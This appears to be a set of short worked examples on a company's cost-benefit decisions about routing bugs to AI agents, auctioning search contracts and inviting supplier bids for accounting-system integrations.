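For ordinary bugs, the company tries the medium agent first and sends failures to the large one, for an average gain of $7.90. In a test on past bugs, using the agents' corrected forecasts raised the gain to $7.93. Asking three agents for forecasts costs 6 cents, more than the 3 cents gained, so the company continues to assign bugs directly.

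The company pays an agreed 37 cents per search. A second-price auction would lower that to 33 cents, the cost of the second-cheapest supplier, but auctioning each search would require three bids at 5 cents each, or 15 cents to save 4. The company has 2,000 searches a month, so it auctions them as one contract. Suppliers prepare more careful bids for a contract this large, and the auction costs $20 in total, or 1 cent per search. After that cost, the company saves 3 cents per search, or $60 a month.

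A supplier can connect an accounting system much more easily if it has worked with that system before, but the company can't see which suppliers have. Sending every job to the supplier with the best record brings an average gain of $120. Inviting bids from the three most suitable suppliers raises this to $138. Each bid costs $3, because the agent has to read the system's documentation, and writing the announcement takes $2 of a developer's time. The net benefit of inviting bids is therefore $7 per job. A fourth bid would add $2 to the gain, less than its $3 cost, so the company invites three.

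The company continues to send one job in ten straight to the supplier with the best record. If one of the three bidders leaves, two bids and the announcement will cost $8. If the benefit of bidding then falls to $7, the company would lose $1 on each auction, which is too little to justify switching before the next monthly review.
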